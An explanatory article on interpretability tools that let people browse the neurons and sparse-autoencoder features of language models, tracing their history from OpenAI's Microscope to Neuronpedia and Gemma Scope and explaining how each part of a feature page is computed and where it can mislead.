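# Neuron and feature browsers as tools for human understanding of AI models

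## What is a feature browser, and what does it let people see?

A feature browser is a website or program for inspecting the internal units of an AI model. It lets a person look up any one of thousands or millions of units, read the texts on which it responds most strongly, and see which words it makes the model more likely to produce. A unit may be a neuron, which is one of the model's basic computing parts, or a feature, which is a pattern that researchers extract from the model with a second, smaller network.

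For example, in May 2024 the AI company Anthropic published a large set of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then its medium-sized language model. A reader who opens feature 34M/31164353 sees the title "Golden Gate Bridge" and a list of short text snippets, most of them cut off mid-word. One mentions a huge park beside the bridge, another a drive to reach the bridge before sunset. Shading shows how strongly the feature responded at each point in the text, from white for no response to orange for the strongest. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) explains that the snippets come from the 20 texts that produced the feature's strongest responses, and that clicking the feature's number opens a larger random sample. Texts that produce weaker responses mention other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and various monuments.

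So far the visitor has only seen that the feature activates on inputs about the bridge. A feature could respond reliably to something without having any function in the model, so Templeton and colleagues also set this feature's activation themselves. When they held it at ten times its highest recorded value, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

### Where the shading comes from

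A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the standard design, in which each layer has two parts. The attention block carries information from one token position to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then works on each position separately.

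Most of the neurons that browsers display are in the MLP blocks. For each token, a neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The output is a single number, called the neuron's activation on that token. "Activation" can also mean the whole list of numbers that a layer produces at one position.

Neither block overwrites what came before. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream:

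$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here $r^{(i)}$ is the residual stream after layer $i$, $a^{(i)}$ is the output of that layer's attention block, and $m^{(i)}$ is the output of its MLP block. The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from the residual stream about halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, and the orange shading shows its activation there for each token.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. These scores determine how likely each token is to come next. A browser can therefore describe a unit both by the text that activates it and by the scores it raises or lowers.

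### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons can be browsed without training anything to find them, but many respond to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a server) and Korean text, so a reader who sees that it is active learns very little about what the model is processing.

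Polysemanticity can also hide patterns inside a model. The same small model had a clear internal pattern for Arabic script, but Bricken and colleagues found only one neuron with any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those examples contained it. The neuron that most closely tracked the pattern responded to a mix of non-English languages. Someone looking through all 512 neurons would have had no reason to suspect that the model treated Arabic separately.

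A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept, instead of a single neuron. The combinations overlap, but they usually remain distinguishable as long as only a few concepts are present at once. Geometrically, each concept is a direction in the space of possible activations, and a space with many dimensions has room for many directions that are almost at right angles to one another.

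Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and polysemantic neurons don't prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample. Take one neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common situations A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing here is in superposition.

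Researchers also disagree about whether neurons are still worth studying. Arora and colleagues found that roughly 200 MLP neurons accounted almost completely for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The best extracted features gave a set of about the same size. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they measured the output of the MLP block, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. However, a small set of neurons can account for a behaviour without each neuron having a meaning that people can understand. When Templeton and colleagues inspected random samples of 50 neurons and 50 features from Claude 3 Sonnet by hand, the neurons were clearly harder to interpret and typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

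### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

If a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space, researchers need a way to find those directions. They usually use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reconstruct each activation vector by combining a few directions from a large set. These directions are called features, and the full set is called the dictionary.

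An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation $\mathbf{x}$, a list of $D$ numbers, and computes how strongly each of $F$ features is present. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, the activation of feature $i$ is

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{enc}_i\right)$$

where $\mathbf{W}^{enc}_{i}$ is a list of $D$ learned weights for that feature, $b^{enc}_i$ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then builds an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ of the original activation:

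$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = f_1(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_1 + f_2(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + f_F(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_F + \mathbf{c}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, again a list of $D$ numbers, and $\mathbf{c}$ is a learned offset that is the same for every input. Training adjusts all these weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \|\mathbf{d}_i\|\, f_i(\mathbf{x})\right]$$

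The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ means an average over many activations, and the double bars give the length of a vector. The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty that grows with the total feature activation, and the researchers set its strength with $\lambda$. Without the penalty, the SAE could use any number of features.

As a toy example, suppose a layer has three neurons and its activation on some token is $\mathbf{x} = (3, 4, 1)$. The SAE has four features, each with a direction of length 1, and the offset is zero. We'll pretend we know what each feature stands for.

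| Feature | Direction | Encoder weights | Constant | Sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Korean text | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2. HTTP requests | (0, 1, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 3. Citations | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4. English dialogue | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |

The values for features 1 and 2 are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero. The decoder adds 0.8 times direction 3 to 4.8 times direction 4 and gets $\hat{\mathbf{x}} = (2.88, 3.84, 0.8)$, which is close to the original. The squared error is 0.08. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the sparsity penalty is $0.4 \times 5.6 = 2.24$, so the total loss is 2.32.

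Features 1, 2 and 3 at strengths 3, 4 and 1 would have rebuilt the activation perfectly, but with a loss of $0.4 \times 8 = 3.2$. The penalty on feature activation makes the SAE represent this token as dialogue with a citation in it, and leave out Korean and HTTP. It also makes the rebuilt numbers all fall slightly short. Features 3 and 4 at strengths 1 and 5 would be exact too, but their loss would be 2.4, and underestimating the activation slightly gives a lower loss. This side effect, known as shrinkage, is a recognised weakness of SAEs with this kind of penalty.

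The first neuron shows a 3, which could come from Korean text at strength 3 or dialogue at strength 5. Someone watching only that neuron couldn't tell which it was.

The real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The "34M" in the bridge feature's number refers to the largest. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to about a third that the features don't capture. Roughly 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning that they never activated on a sample of ten million tokens.

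### Is a feature a real part of the model?

Neurons are part of the model itself, while features come from an SAE that someone trained with a particular dictionary size, sparsity penalty $\lambda$ and random starting point. Different choices might have produced different features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) repeated the training and changed only the random starting point. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had a close counterpart in the second run. Some of the unmatched features were still interpretable. In a smaller model, one was labelled "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and the label predicted the feature's behaviour well. Its nearest partner in the other run responded to stray characters inside longer words. The Supreme Court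 feature's page in a browser would have looked convincing, and a user would have had no way of knowing that another run of the same training had produced nothing like it.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) later reported more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an older and smaller model, and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Much of the gap between 75% and 30% probably comes from the set-up, because these dictionaries had only 16,384 features, overlap tends to fall as dictionaries grow, and the test for a match was looser. The stable features accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions, while the unstable ones tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Even the unstable features, taken together, covered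 much the same region of activation space in every run, though each SAE divided that region differently.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that features from a large dictionary often break down into combinations of features from a smaller one, so using a larger dictionary doesn't simply bring the features closer to the smallest meaningful parts.

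An obvious theme among the snippets on a feature's page is weaker evidence than it looks that the SAE has found something the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and many rare, and tested how well four types of SAE recovered them. Three types found only 7–9% of the features and the fourth found 43%, though all four reconstructed the activations reasonably well. The researchers also trained SAEs on real language models with some of the SAEs' parts frozen at random values or held close to them. These SAEs scored 0.87 on a standard test of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones.

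Part of the confusion comes from the word "feature". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that it can mean a neuron, a direction or a node in a larger mechanism, depending on who is writing. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) also distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, which is the thing inside the system that carries information, from its content, which is what the information is about. For the bridge feature, the vehicle is a direction in Claude's residual stream and the content is supposedly the Golden Gate Bridge. A browser page shows the direction's number beside a name for the content, which makes the link between them look more settled than it is.

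Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Barez and colleagues advise treating an SAE's features as one of several possible ways to break up the activations, workable but approximate. That advice seems about right for browser users too. The orange shading accurately records what one SAE computed, but the page alone can't show how closely that matches the model's own working.

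### Who browses, and what for

Researchers are the most obvious users. Bricken and colleagues released two kinds of view with their 2023 paper: one lists the texts that activate a given feature, and the other lists every feature active on each token of a given text. Much of this work now happens on Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that hosts data from many research groups. According to its *Introduction*, the platform covers SAE features and 8.6 million MLP neurons in 10 models, and lets visitors search, test their own text and alter a model's output without setting up any software. The collection is larger than five terabytes, according to the platform's home page (Neuronpedia, 2026).

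Auditors, who check models for dangerous behaviour, are another natural audience, but the tools for them are less mature. Neuronpedia's developers have experimented with "Safety Dashboards" for particular models. They have also adapted their controls for changing a model's output into a prototype for red-teaming, which means attacking a system to expose its faults.

*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains the method to students with clickable diagrams and a searchable map of 16,384 features from one of Google's Gemma models. Some people are just curious. In 2024, Anthropic put a version of Claude online for 24 hours with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. When someone asked how to spend $10, it would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll (Anthropic, *Golden Gate Claude*).

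People understandably enjoy browsing features, but it's less clear what they learn from it. Reading a feature's page may help someone predict what the model will do or catch a fault they would otherwise have missed, or it may mostly leave them feeling that they have looked inside the model.

It is also unclear how much of what visitors conclude comes from the design of the page. In the launch post, *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the platform's team warned that the strongest examples for a feature can mislead. For example, a visitor who sees only the top 20 texts for the Golden Gate Bridge feature will say that it stands for one bridge in San Francisco, while a visitor who also sees the weaker responses may well say that it stands for famous landmarks, with that bridge as the best example.

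## How did viewers of single neurons become browsers of millions of features?

OpenAI released one of the first neuron browsers, Microscope, in April 2020. It covered eight models that recognise images. According to InfoQ (2020), visitors could see which pictures made a neuron fire strongly, along with computer-generated images meant to show what the neuron responds to.

OpenAI wanted *Microscope* to let outsiders check researchers' claims about neurons. Its launch page gives an example: a researcher might say that a neuron in the model InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector from an earlier layer. Every neuron had its own web address, so a sceptical reader could open the pages for all three and judge the claim. Looking at a neuron had previously taken minutes, and producing images for whole networks could take hundreds of hours of computing. With the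 images ready in advance, it took seconds. Later browsers also gave each unit its own precomputed page.

The method for making artificial images didn't work for language models, because it adjusts pixels in small steps to strengthen a neuron's response, and there is nothing halfway between two words. Neuroscope, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda put online in 2022, therefore used real text. For every neuron in 25 mostly small language models, it showed the 20 passages that activated the neuron most, each 1,024 tokens long. Garde, Kran and Barez (2023) report in *DeepDecipher* that Nanda ran some of the models over 9 billion tokens to find these passages. In one of the models, neuron 456 fires on the word "the" after "love", in what look like comments on arts-and-crafts blogs.

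Visitors to Neuroscope had to work out for themselves what those passages had in common, which is manageable for one neuron but not feasible for a few hundred thousand.

### Labels for every neuron

On 9 May 2023, OpenAI published a viewer in which every neuron already had a label. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of a 2019 model. GPT-4 then scored how well each description predicted the neuron's behaviour.

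The results were poor for most neurons. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had labels that scored at least 0.8. It took such a score to mean that the label accounted for most of what the neuron did on its strongest examples. The researchers found most of these neurons "not very interesting". They also came across many interesting neurons that GPT-4 had failed to understand, so a visitor who chose neurons by score would have seen mainly uninteresting ones.

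Later in 2023, Garde and colleagues put several of these resources on one site, DeepDecipher. It offered Neuroscope's passages for all 25 models and GPT-4's labels for the two models that had them. Its main addition was a search for neurons that respond to a given word. In a six-layer model, a search for "apple" returned eight neurons. After looking at the neurons' pages, the researchers judged that five responded to the company and two to the fruit, and that one was ambiguous.

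Garde and colleagues also counted the neurons for emotion words (20 for "love", nine for "happy", none for "morose") as a rough measure of the model's emotional specificity. This measure is much less reliable, because the counts may mostly reflect how common each word is, and a model can represent "morose" with a combination of neurons even if no single neuron responds strongly to it. The researchers acknowledged that they had barely tested how usable the site was.

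Neuronpedia took a different approach to bad labels and asked the public for better ones. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started the site in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data from OpenAI and Neuroscope. William Saunders, who had helped build OpenAI's viewer, advised him informally. The site soon became a guessing game in which players saw the examples that activated a neuron most strongly, then voted for an existing label or wrote their own. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) describes a full role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop.

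Players submitted more than 10,000 labels, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. Most of GPT-4's labels had scored poorly, so they were fairly easy to beat, and the scores themselves came from a language model. Still, the result suggests that people could often spot patterns that the best model of the time had missed.

### From neurons to dictionaries

Better labels couldn't solve the problem of polysemantic neurons, because the most accurate label for such a neuron is a list of unrelated things. Lin had said that the game might fail because neurons could be the wrong unit to explain.

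In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues released a browser for features instead of neurons. It covered 90 dictionaries from one-layer language models, ranging in size from 512 features, as many as the layer had neurons, to 131,072. The researchers suggested starting with A/1, which has 4,096 features. Shan Carter and Chris Olah, who had worked on Microscope, co-wrote the paper.

Besides the texts that activate a feature, the pages listed its logit effects, meaning how much it directly raises or lowers the model's score for each possible next token. OpenAI's labels had covered only the text that activates a neuron. OpenAI illustrated what this leaves out with a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might cause the model to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences, and the activating texts would look the same either way. A list of logit effects could help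 distinguish the two, because only the first kind of neuron would be expected to raise the scores of capitalised words in general.

These were still features of a tiny model with no practical use. In May 2024 Anthropic released a browser for features of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial product. The largest dictionary had 34 million features, about 8,000 times as many as A/1. OpenAI followed in June with 16 million features from GPT-4, as the programmer Simon Willison noted at the time.

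Anthropic's largest dictionary has about 12 million features, not counting dead ones. At one minute per feature and 2,000 hours a year, a person would need about a century to look at them all. A dedicated researcher using Microscope could hope to look at a good share of a layer's neurons. Visitors to the newer browsers see only a tiny sample of the features, so it matters a great deal how they reach the ones they look at.

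Neuronpedia changed from a game into a platform for researchers in the same period. Joseph Bloom, an independent researcher, had trained SAEs on every layer of GPT-2 Small. Lin loaded about the first 3,000 features from each of the 12 layers into Neuronpedia and added a version of Anthropic's page layout. He closed the game in early 2024, with Bloom helping to set the site's direction. Lin later explained that the game had served only "one facet of a specific research question".

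The new Neuronpedia let visitors type in any sentence and see how a feature responded, which Anthropic's browser couldn't do. GPT-2 Small is an open model, so the site could run it on new text. Visitors with a theory about a feature could try to disprove it, instead of only reading more examples that someone else had selected.

### Every layer of an open model

By mid-2024, browsers offered either a very large dictionary for a closed model or fairly modest ones for small open models. Few outsiders could afford to train much better ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), released on 31 July, partly filled this gap with more than 400 SAEs for the open models Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Neuronpedia hosted the interactive version.

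DeepMind used about 15% of the computing power that had gone into training the 9B model, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly a million times the size of English Wikipedia. The finished SAEs had hundreds of billions of parameters, many times more than the two models combined.

DeepMind's Gemma Scope has more than 30 million features, spread over every layer at an average of about 75,000 per SAE. Anthropic's collection is similar in size, at 34 million, but comes from a single dictionary at one point in the model. Covering every layer lets researchers follow how an idea changes from one layer to the next, but the same idea can also appear repeatedly. DeepMind said that many of the features probably overlap, so the total is not a count of distinct concepts.

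A second version followed in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 family. It covers ten models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, five of them trained to follow instructions. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists SAEs for three places in every layer, as well as transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate what a layer computes. Most dictionaries have about 16,000 or 262,000 features, and a few layers have versions with up to a million.

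The size of the release creates a new difficulty for users, who have to choose a model, a layer, a place within the layer, a dictionary size and a level of sparsity before they see a single feature. The announcement recommends dictionaries of 262,000 features, with 30 to 60 active at a time, for most people who want to find features linked to some behaviour. This advice is sensible, but it is based on practical considerations, and a different dictionary would give the visitor a different set of features. By then DeepMind had cut back its own basic research on SAEs and offered the suite mainly as a resource for others.

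### Why plain neurons came back

Neuronpedia hosted 11 models in March 2025. Its home page now lists about 40, and visitors can search more than 50 million features and other directions. The site also covers over 36,000 attention heads, the separate parts of attention blocks, and has tools for tracing how features influence one another.

On 9 November 2026, Neuronpedia brought back neurons as well. Its blog announced 8.6 million of them from nine models, and the site's current documentation lists ten models. Community researchers had contributed 1.3 million labels, so most of the neurons still don't have one.

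Neurons are attractive partly because anyone who can run an open model can record what they do. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons*, for example, provides 32 short snippets for each of that model's 458,752 neurons, along with a simple viewer. Training a good set of SAEs for every layer is much more work, and someone has to repeat it for each new model.

Neurons are also an exact part of the model's computation, whereas an SAE leaves an error term that nobody can interpret. Arora and colleagues make this argument and add that researchers can follow the same neurons throughout a model's training without fitting a new SAE at each stage. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. The researchers found small groups of neurons that handled individual steps, such as identifying the state from the city, and changed the model's answer by altering them.

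Confidence in SAEs had fallen too. Paulo and Belrose had shown that two training runs can produce quite different features, and other studies had found that SAEs didn't always beat simpler methods. The expense of an SAE is harder to justify if its features are also an imperfect guide to the model.

Even so, the original complaint about neurons holds. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating AI agents just to explain polysemantic neurons. Arora and colleagues' results concern groups of neurons that together produce a behaviour, and they don't make any single neuron's page easier to read. The best reason to include neurons in a browser is probably to check features against them, since neurons don't depend on how someone trained an SAE.

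Modern neurons are also harder to display than the ones in Neuroscope. Models such as Llama and OLMo use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums of their inputs instead of one, here called $g$ and $u$, and combine them:

$$\text{activation} = \text{Swish}(g) \times u, \qquad \text{Swish}(g) = \frac{g}{1+e^{-g}}$$

Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. If $g$ and $u$ are both 3, the activation is about 8.6. If both are −3, the minus signs cancel and the activation is again positive, but only about 0.4. A list of the strongest examples would show the first case and leave out the second, even if the second had a clearer meaning.

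*GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) describes a neuron like this in the last layer of OLMo-7B. Judging by its output weights, it should promote the word "again". But the two strongest examples with both sums positive were on "door" and on the end of "volcanoes", with no obvious pattern. When both sums were negative, which happened about 17% of the time, the strongest examples were closely related to "again". Many came where it was a plausible next word, such as after "once". A page in the style of Neuroscope would have missed this pattern, but the *GLUScope* viewer shows separate examples for all four combinations of signs. The researchers picked this neuron to demonstrate their tool, so it doesn't tell us how common the problem is.

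### Who pays for the browsers, and which models are missing

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind produced their own collections, while Neuronpedia depends on outside money. Its home page lists supporters including Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, Anthropic, Manifund and Decode Research, the organisation behind the site. Lin argues for funding it on AI safety grounds, saying that even a 0.01% better chance of a good outcome from advanced AI would be worth the effort.

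Browsers can disappear when the people running them turn to other work. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a browser for Llama 3 8B, but the company had retired the demo by February 2026. Neuronpedia is better protected because Lin released its code and more than four terabytes of data in March 2025, so anyone can host a copy.

Neuronpedia covers only open models, from developers such as Google, Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek, so it doesn't include Claude or Gemini. Its OpenAI models are GPT-2 Small, gpt-oss-20b and a small research model for Python code, but not GPT-4 or its closed successors. Anthropic helps fund the site and has released several research tools through it, which visitors use on other developers' models. People outside Anthropic can read the Claude features that the company has published, but they can't enter their own sentences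 to see which of those features activate.

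## What does a feature's page show, and how is each part computed?

Feature pages look similar across sites because most follow the layout that Anthropic introduced in 2023. *SAEDashboard*, an open-source program for generating such pages, began as a copy of it. A typical example is Neuronpedia's page for feature 911 in a Gemma Scope dictionary for the residual stream after layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B. A language model wrote the label at the top, "references to various types of bridges". The rest of the page is data that readers can use to check the label.

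### The examples and how much they cover

To build the page, Neuronpedia ran Gemma on 36,864 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each passage was 128 tokens long, for a total of about 4.7 million tokens. Neuronpedia recorded the feature's activation on every token and kept the passages where it was highest.

The shading on these passages doesn't show which words made the feature active, because the activation on a token can depend on anything earlier in the text, including words the snippet leaves out. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) found that many features no longer activated on their own examples after the researchers trimmed the examples to ten tokens on either side. Even a 128-token passage can't show a feature responding to something that takes a whole chapter to establish.

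The page also gives an "activations density" of 0.041%. This is the firing rate, the share of tokens on which the feature's activation is above zero. It is useful for working out how much of the feature's activity the examples cover. If a feature fires on a fraction $p$ of $N$ tokens, and the page shows $k$ examples, then

$$\text{share shown} = \frac{k}{N \times p}$$

For instance, a feature that fires on 0.05% of 10 million tokens fires 5,000 times. Twenty top examples cover 20 of those 5,000 cases, or 0.4%. (This counts one activation per snippet. A snippet often contains several, so the true share is somewhat higher.)

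The same sum for four real Neuronpedia pages gives very different answers, assuming 20 examples on each:

| Feature's subject, from its label | Tokens searched | Firing rate | Times it fired | Share shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboards in code | 3.1 million | 0.003% | about 94 | about 21% |
| Bridges | 4.7 million | 0.041% | about 1,900 | about 1% |
| The word "Golden" | 4.7 million | 0.053% | about 2,500 | 0.8% |
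| Web addresses | 122 million | 0.253% | about 308,000 | 0.006% |

A reader can see a good part of what the dashboard feature does, but almost nothing of what the web-address feature does. The sample is also far from random. Suppose a tenth of a feature's activations come from a second, unrelated subject. Twenty randomly chosen examples would miss that subject only about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$). The top 20 examples would always miss it if it caused only weak activations.

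### Weaker activations

Many pages therefore include a histogram of the feature's activations, along with examples from lower down the range. The histogram shows how many tokens fall at each strength, but readers need the examples to judge whether the weak activations have the same meaning as the strong ones. Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to the highest recorded activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from each.

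These samples help a reader judge a feature's specificity, which is how often the supposed concept is present when the feature is active (statisticians call this precision). Bricken and colleagues measured it for a feature that responds to Arabic script, which is easy to detect automatically. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 25% when the feature was barely active and 98% at activations above 5. Even 25% is nearly 200 times the background rate, so the weak activations still carried some information about Arabic, but someone who read only those examples would mostly have seen text that wasn't Arabic.

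There is no simple test for whether a text is about the Golden Gate Bridge, so Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same company, grade about 1,000 activations of the bridge feature from the SAE's training data. They gave it a rubric for how well a text fits the feature's description. It rated all the texts with strong activations as highly consistent with the description, and the ratings fell as the activations got weaker.

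The researchers also checked some of the grades by hand. They weren't sure why the weaker activations fitted the description less well. The model might use activation strength to express confidence, or the feature might respond most to central examples of a concept and less to related ones. The SAE might also have failed to separate two features cleanly, or the description might be slightly wrong. A weak response to Alcatraz is part of what the feature means if the second explanation is right, but an error if the SAE is at fault.

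Templeton and colleagues weren't very worried about the weakest activations, because strong ones have the most influence on the model's behaviour. They picked the bridge feature and three others because they were easy to describe, so these results don't show how specific a typical feature is.

### What the examples leave out

Sensitivity, the reverse of specificity, is how often the feature is active when the concept is present. A list of examples gives almost no evidence about sensitivity because it includes only text that activated the feature. A reader of the bridge page, for example, never sees the sentences about bridges on which the feature stayed at zero.

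Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure. They would have needed an unbiased set of texts about the concept, and the feature might represent something narrower than its description, in which case it would correctly stay inactive on some of those texts. Instead, they ran a basic check using the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on every sentence. This is good evidence that the feature isn't tied to the English name, but an encyclopedia's opening sentence is a very easy test for a bridge feature.

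Tian and colleagues later found a way to test the sensitivity of thousands of features. For each feature, they showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated it and asked for ten similar ones, without giving the model a label for the feature. The sensitivity score is the fraction of the new texts that activate the feature. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had very good interpretability scores, but 82 of these activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

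The generated texts failed mostly because of the features, not because they were poor imitations. The researchers had people compare 62 of the failed texts with real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated the feature.

Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85–0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92–0.94 with 65,000. The true averages may well be lower, because the researchers had to leave out rare features and those that needed a longer context, which together made up 79% of the largest dictionaries.

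When a feature doesn't fire on a token where it would be expected to, another feature may fire there instead. In several examples, the Arabic feature didn't fire on the prefix "al-" ("the"), but a second Arabic feature fired in exactly those places. Someone using only the first feature's page to judge when the model recognises Arabic would have been wrong about those tokens.

### The words a feature promotes

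The bridge page has two lists of tokens, headed "positive logits" and "negative logits". These are the feature's logit effects, and the software calculates them from the weights alone, without any text. For a feature in the residual stream, the effect on token $t$ is

$$\ell_t = \mathbf{u}_t \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction and $\mathbf{u}_t$ is the row for token $t$ in the model's output matrix, which converts the residual stream into scores. Doing this for every token at once means multiplying the whole matrix by the direction.

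The English-dialogue feature from the earlier toy example has direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). If its layer feeds straight into the scores and the row for "said" is (1, 2, 0), the feature's logit effect on "said" is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. The feature's activation was 4.8, so it adds about 10.6 to the score for "said".

On the bridge page, the top ten tokens are all forms or fragments of "bridge", with effects from 1.88 to 2.42. The bottom ten, which include the French "pitié" and the programming term "endphp", have no obvious theme. The top tokens support the label, but they probably don't mean that Gemma predicts "bridge" as the next word, since people rarely write it twice in a row. The feature is in an early layer, and its direction may just resemble the model's representation of the input word.

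Neuronpedia's list of promoted tokens is more revealing for the "Golden" feature, in layer 20. The feature's four labels variously mention the San Francisco landmark, awards and sports teams, but the list includes "rod" and "retriever", which suggests that the feature also helps to complete "goldenrod" and "golden retriever". The list also contains unrelated fragments such as "ftagPool". For the web-address feature, the top of the list is full of emoji and provides no useful information about the label. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* instead examines a feature's effects on the whole vocabulary, using statistics such as their spread and skew to distinguish kinds of feature.

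Bricken and colleagues pointed out that the lists can also overstate a feature's influence. The effects may be tiny once multiplied by realistic activations. The feature might fire only where other features have already made the promoted tokens very unlikely. The calculation has to approximate a rescaling step the model applies just before it computes the scores. In a model with several layers, the calculation also ignores everything later layers do with the feature, which could be most of the influence of a feature in layer 6.

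Bricken and colleagues' own pages include a more direct check. The researchers set the feature to zero, reran the model on each example and underlined the tokens whose predictions changed. In one example, removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting every token in Arabic script and better at predicting the full stop.

### Similar features

Another panel lists the features whose directions are most similar, using cosine similarity:

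$$\text{similarity}(i,j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|}$$

The result is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. In the toy dictionary, the dialogue feature has a similarity of 0.8 with the HTTP request feature and 0 with the citation feature.

Templeton and colleagues found that nearby features usually had related meanings. The features closest to the Golden Gate Bridge feature included Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park in San Francisco. Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were further out, followed by tourist destinations elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye. The panel can show a reader that a concept is spread over several features. But it doesn't show whether two features are ever active together, and in the toy dictionary two unrelated subjects have a score of 0.8.

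### Testing and steering a feature

*SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to these pages, also describes a box where visitors can type their own text, rather than rely on text someone else collected, and see the feature's activation on each token.

Templeton and colleagues used this kind of test well on another Claude feature, which fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a piece of Python code. To check whether the feature was specific to Python, they tried similar bugs in two other programming languages, and it fired on those too. It didn't fire on typos in English prose, so it wasn't detecting spelling mistakes in general. It also fired on code that divided by zero, which isn't a spelling mistake. They concluded that it represents many kinds of error in code, though not necessarily every kind. These tests were much more useful than typing in more examples that ought to make the feature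 fire, because each could have ruled out an explanation that fitted all the earlier results.

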